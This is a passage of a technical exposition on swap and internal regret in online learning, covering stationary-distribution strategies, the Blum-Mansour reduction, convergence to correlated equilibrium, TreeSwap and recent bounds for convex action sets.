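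The player needs a mixed action for which all these coefficients are zero. If s is positive, dividing W by s gives the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a random process that moves from i to j with probability W(i,j)/s. The coefficients are all zero exactly when the mixed action a is a stationary distribution, meaning that a step of the chain leaves it unchanged. Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, so the negative orthant is a B-set.

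Take two actions, with weight 3 on the map "1 to 2" and weight 1 on the map "2 to 1". The first map leaves action 2 alone and the second leaves action 1 alone, so both rows of W are (1, 3) and s = 4. The stationary distribution is (1/4, 3/4). If the payoffs are (1, 0), then

- the regret for "1 to 2" is 1/4 × (0 − 1) = −1/4, which contributes −3/4 after weighting;
- the regret for "2 to 1" is 3/4 × (1 − 0) = 3/4, which contributes 3/4.

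The contributions cancel whatever the payoffs are. Regret matching for external regret would also play (1/4, 3/4) if the regrets against actions 1 and 2 were 1 and 3.

With three actions, gains and losses may cancel around a cycle instead of in pairs. Suppose the weights are 2 on "1 to 2", 1 on "2 to 3" and 1 on "3 to 1". The player then uses (1/5, 2/5, 2/5), which makes probability times weight equal to 2/5 for each replacement. If the payoffs are (1, 0, 0.5), the contributions are −2/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which sum to zero.

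Fishelson and Mohri reverse the argument, using the minimax theorem to prove that stationary distributions exist. A player who knew b could play a best action, and then no replacement would improve the payoff. By the minimax theorem, some mixed action a therefore makes ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ at most zero for every b. Replacing each payoff b(i) by 1 − b(i) reverses the sign of the inner product, so it must be zero for every b. The coefficient of each b(i) is then zero, which means that a is stationary. The same argument shows that only stationary mixed actions satisfy the condition.

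### Why the player has to mix

A pure action is stationary only if the chain never leaves it. In the two-action example, action 1 gives an inner product of 3(b(2) − b(1)) and action 2 gives b(1) − b(2). The opponent can make either one positive, so neither pure action satisfies the condition.

Varying her pure action from round to round doesn't help the player if the opponent can predict it. He gives the action she is about to play a payoff of 0 and all the others a payoff of 1. She earns nothing, while any map that replaces every action with another would have earned 1 per round, so her average swap regret is 1. She plays at least one of the d actions in at least 1/d of the rounds, so her internal regret is at least 1/d.

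### The rate

With the simplex over maps as the generator X, σ_X(r̄_T) is the largest average regret over all maps in Φ. The entropy regulariser has Δ = log N and K = 1, and each payoff coordinate is between −1 and 1, so M = 1. The general theorem gives

largest average regret ≤ 2√((log N)/T).

Kwon uses payoffs between −1 and 1, for which the bound is twice as large. In each round the player computes exponential weights over the maps, builds W and plays a stationary distribution. The table gives the bounds for T = 100,000.

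| Regret | Number of maps N | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | d | 0.0096 | 0.014 |
| Internal | d(d − 1) | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Swap | d^d | 0.030 | 0.14 |

The bound on internal regret is at most √2 times the bound on external regret, because log N at most doubles. For swap regret, log N is d log d, so the rate becomes √(d(log d)/T). This is better than the bound obtained by multiplying the internal bound by d, which would be 0.13 for 10 actions. If the player draws pure actions, sampling adds the same term as for external regret.

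### One learner for each action

Ten actions have 10 billion maps, and Kwon points out that the strategy has to store a weight for each. For the full set of maps, though, the weights factorise. Since R_T(φ) is a sum with one term for each action, exp(ηR_T(φ)) is a product with one factor for each action. If the player steers by expected payoffs, the chain's transition probability from i to j is then simply

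proportional to exp(ηR_T(i→j)), with each row normalised to sum to 1.

The player needs only the d² totals R_T(i→j). The linear-map rule leads to the same conclusion. The totals for single replacements determine the totals for all maps, and the corresponding generator is the set of transition matrices.

This is a special case of a method by Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*. They start from any algorithm for external regret and run one copy for each action. Copy i recommends a distribution p_i, which becomes row i of the transition matrix. The player uses a stationary distribution a, so that

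a = a(1)p_1 + … + a(d)p_d,

and reports the payoff list a(i)b to copy i. Together the copies earn a(1)⟨b, p_1⟩ + … + a(d)⟨b, p_d⟩ = ⟨b, a⟩, exactly what the player earns. If copy i had always recommended φ(i), the copies would have earned what the player would have earned under φ. Her swap regret is therefore the sum of the copies' external regrets.

Fishelson and Mohri also describe swap regret with only d² coordinates. Column i of their payoff matrix lists the losses of all d actions, multiplied by a(i). In the target, entry i is the smallest in column i, so no other action would have lost less when the player used i. They measure distance by adding the largest change in each column. The average swap regret is then twice the distance to the target, because two entries that differ by g can be made equal by moving each by g/2.

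### Convergence to correlated equilibrium

Internal regret matters in game theory because of correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a distribution μ that everyone knows, and privately tells each player her own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from her recommendation when the others follow theirs.

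Let u(i,c) be a player's payoff when she plays i and the others play the combination c. For every pair of her actions i and j, the sum over all c of

μ(i,c)(u(j,c) − u(i,c))

must be at most zero, and the same must hold for every other player.

Suppose the players repeat the game, and let μ_T be the empirical distribution of play, meaning the share of the first T rounds in which each combination of actions was played. If the others play c_t in round t, the player faces the payoff list b_t(j) = u(j,c_t). Her average internal regret for replacing i by j, computed from the actions actually drawn, is the sum of u(j,c_t) − u(i,c_t) over the rounds in which she played i, divided by T. Grouping these rounds by c gives the sum above with μ = μ_T. So if every player's average internal regret is at most ε, μ_T satisfies all the equilibrium conditions to within ε.

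It remains to show that μ_T gets close to the set of correlated equilibria when every player's internal regret vanishes. Otherwise, for some δ > 0, μ_T would be at least δ away from the set for infinitely many T. Distributions over finitely many combinations form a compact set, so a subsequence of these μ_T would converge to a limit μ, also at least δ away. But the equilibrium conditions are continuous and hold at μ_T to within an error that tends to zero, so they hold exactly at μ. Then μ would be a correlated equilibrium, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that at least one correlated equilibrium exists.

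The players can achieve this without knowing each other's payoffs. Each runs the internal-regret strategy and draws her action independently of the others, given the past. Her opponents' current actions then don't depend on her draw, so the guarantee for drawn actions applies and her internal regret vanishes with probability 1. The empirical distribution may keep moving within the set of equilibria.

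Vanishing external regret gives only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to a fixed action before she hears her recommendation. She may still gain by deviating after she hears it, as the opening example shows. The second player has two actions, left and right, and gets the same payoff whatever happens. Left gives the first player's three actions payoffs of (0.5, 0, 1), and right gives them (0, 1, 0). The mediator recommends action 1 with left half the time, and action 2 with right the other half. No fixed action earns the first player more than the 0.75 she gets on average by obeying, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But when the mediator recommends action 1, she knows that the second player will play left, and she does better with action 3.

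Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra introduced internal regret in 1997 and proved that players can reach the set of correlated equilibria. In their method, each player makes calibrated forecasts of what the others will do and plays a best reply to those forecasts, much as the player in load balancing responds to forecast costs.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, found a procedure that needs no forecasts. A player who has just played i switches to j with probability proportional to her positive regret for not having played j, and otherwise plays i again. She takes one step of the Markov chain each round instead of computing its stationary distribution. When all players use this procedure, the empirical distribution of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1.

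### Fewer rounds when there are many actions

Blum and Mansour's method reaches an average swap regret of ε after on the order of d(log d)/ε² rounds, while reaching the same level of external regret takes only on the order of (log d)/ε² rounds. Blum and Mansour, and later Shinji Ito, proved that part of this gap is unavoidable for a player who must choose a pure action in each round, because such a player needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to d. They left open whether a player who can play a mixed action could do better.

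Two groups answered this question independently in late 2023, and both papers appeared at the STOC conference in 2024. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, reached swap regret ε in

(log d/ε²)^O(1/ε)

rounds. Peng and Rubinstein found nearly the same algorithm and a bound of (log d/ε)^O(1/ε). For a fixed ε, both bounds grow only like a power of log d.

TreeSwap, an algorithm by Dagan and colleagues, runs several copies of an external-regret algorithm at different speeds. Suppose the external-regret algorithm reaches an average external regret of ε in 10 rounds, and the player uses three copies over 1,000 rounds.

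- The slowest copy changes its mixed action every 100 rounds.
- The middle copy changes its mixed action every 10 rounds and starts afresh every 100.
- The fastest copy changes its mixed action every round and starts afresh every 10.

Each copy learns from the average payoffs since its last change. The player uses an equal mixture of the three current mixed actions.

For the proof, let S_n be the average payoff from the best fixed action in each block of n rounds, where the action may differ between blocks. The slowest copy competes with the best fixed action over all 1,000 rounds, so it earns at least S_1000 − ε. It holds each mixed action for 100 rounds, so no replacement of its actions could earn more than S_100. Its swap regret is therefore at most S_100 − S_1000 + ε. In the same way, the middle copy has at most S_10 − S_100 + ε and the fastest at most S_1 − S_10 + ε. When we average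 the three bounds, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

(S_1 − S_1000)/3 + ε ≤ 1/3 + ε.

With k copies that each need M rounds to reach external regret ε, the swap regret is at most 1/k + ε after M^k rounds. The number of actions affects this bound only through M.

TreeSwap's bound improves on Blum and Mansour's only when the number of actions is enormous. For 1,000 actions and a swap regret of 0.2, Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights needs about 86,000 rounds, while TreeSwap with the same learners needs about 9 × 10²⁰, even with the best choice of k. If the player has 2^1000 pure strategies, as in a game with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, TreeSwap's bound is about 10³³ rounds and Blum and Mansour's exceeds 10³⁰⁰.

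The result has had more effect on theory than on practice. Dagan and colleagues used it to compute approximate correlated equilibria of sequential games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, for any fixed ε, where earlier algorithms took exponential time. They also showed that approximate correlated equilibria exist for some infinite action sets, which had been an open question. For a player who sees only the payoff of the action she drew, they reduced the number of rounds needed from order d² log d to roughly order d, again for fixed ε.

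Peng and Rubinstein showed that players with d actions each who don't know each other's payoffs can reach an approximate correlated equilibrium in (log d)^O(1/ε) rounds. They also found that in a two-player game, an algorithm can find such an equilibrium after looking up about d of the d² payoff entries, up to powers of log d. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium requires looking up nearly all of them.

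Both papers prove that the exponential dependence on 1/ε is not just a weakness of the algorithm. In Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound, an opponent who fixes his payoffs in advance can force a total swap regret of order

min(T/log T, √(d^(1−o(1)) T)).

A player therefore needs a number of rounds either nearly proportional to d or exponential in 1/ε. The lower bound by Dagan and colleagues has a smaller exponent but also holds when the payoffs in each round sum to at most 1.

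### Actions in a convex set

Additional structure can remove this trade-off. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves total swap regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the player chooses a single number and the losses are convex and don't change too steeply. The best earlier bound was of order T^(2/3).

Sequential games do not have enough structure for this. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) transfers a lower bound from such games to problems in which each action is a list of d zeros and ones, like the item selections in an earlier section. For some sets of actions, the opponent can force swap regret of order T/(log T)⁶ until T is exponential in a power of d, so no algorithm can guarantee regret of order T^p for any p < 1 over that range.

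One way around this is to measure regret against fewer maps. Linear swap regret uses only affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) from the action set to itself. On the simplex, these are mixtures of the maps in Φ, so linear swap regret is the same as swap regret. On other convex sets, it is generally weaker.

Geoffrey Gordon, Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks extended the stationary-distribution method to such sets in 2008. A learning algorithm chooses an affine map, and the player uses a fixed point of that map. The total regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the dimension of the action set. But the algorithm has to optimise over all affine maps from the set to itself, which is intractable for general convex sets. The first efficient algorithm, from 2025, had a regret bound of order d⁴√T or worse and relied on a slow optimisation method in every round.

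In *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) lowered the efficient bound to order d√T, which reduces the number of rounds needed for an average regret of ε from order d⁸/ε² to order d²/ε². They use Bernstein and Shimkin's strategy with a payoff vector that contains the opponent's loss vector and all products of its coordinates with those of the player's action. The response to a loss vector is the action with the smallest loss. The player solves one scalar game per round, without having to search through the affine maps.

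The maps still affect the bound, because linear swap regret is at most the product of 2T, the distance to the target, and the largest size of an affine map from the set to itself. This size can be very large when the set is long and thin. For a rectangle 100 units long and 0.01 units wide, one such map stretches the short side onto the long side, by a factor of 10,000. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore change coordinates so that the largest ellipsoid inside the set becomes a ball of radius 1. They rescale the losses in the opposite way, which leaves the regret unchanged.

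They also proved that when T is at least of order d⁴, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d√T on every convex set. Blum and Mansour's method achieves order √(dT log d) on the simplex, so some convex sets are strictly harder.

Their algorithm also controls profile swap regret, which measures how much a strategic opponent can manipulate the player. For example, an opponent who knows that the player uses exponential weights can exploit her predictable reactions even though her external regret is low. If her profile swap regret vanishes, he can't gain from such manipulation in the long run.

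The change of coordinates may take a lot of computation, which Anagnostides and colleagues do not count in the running time. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach order d√T without this change of coordinates.
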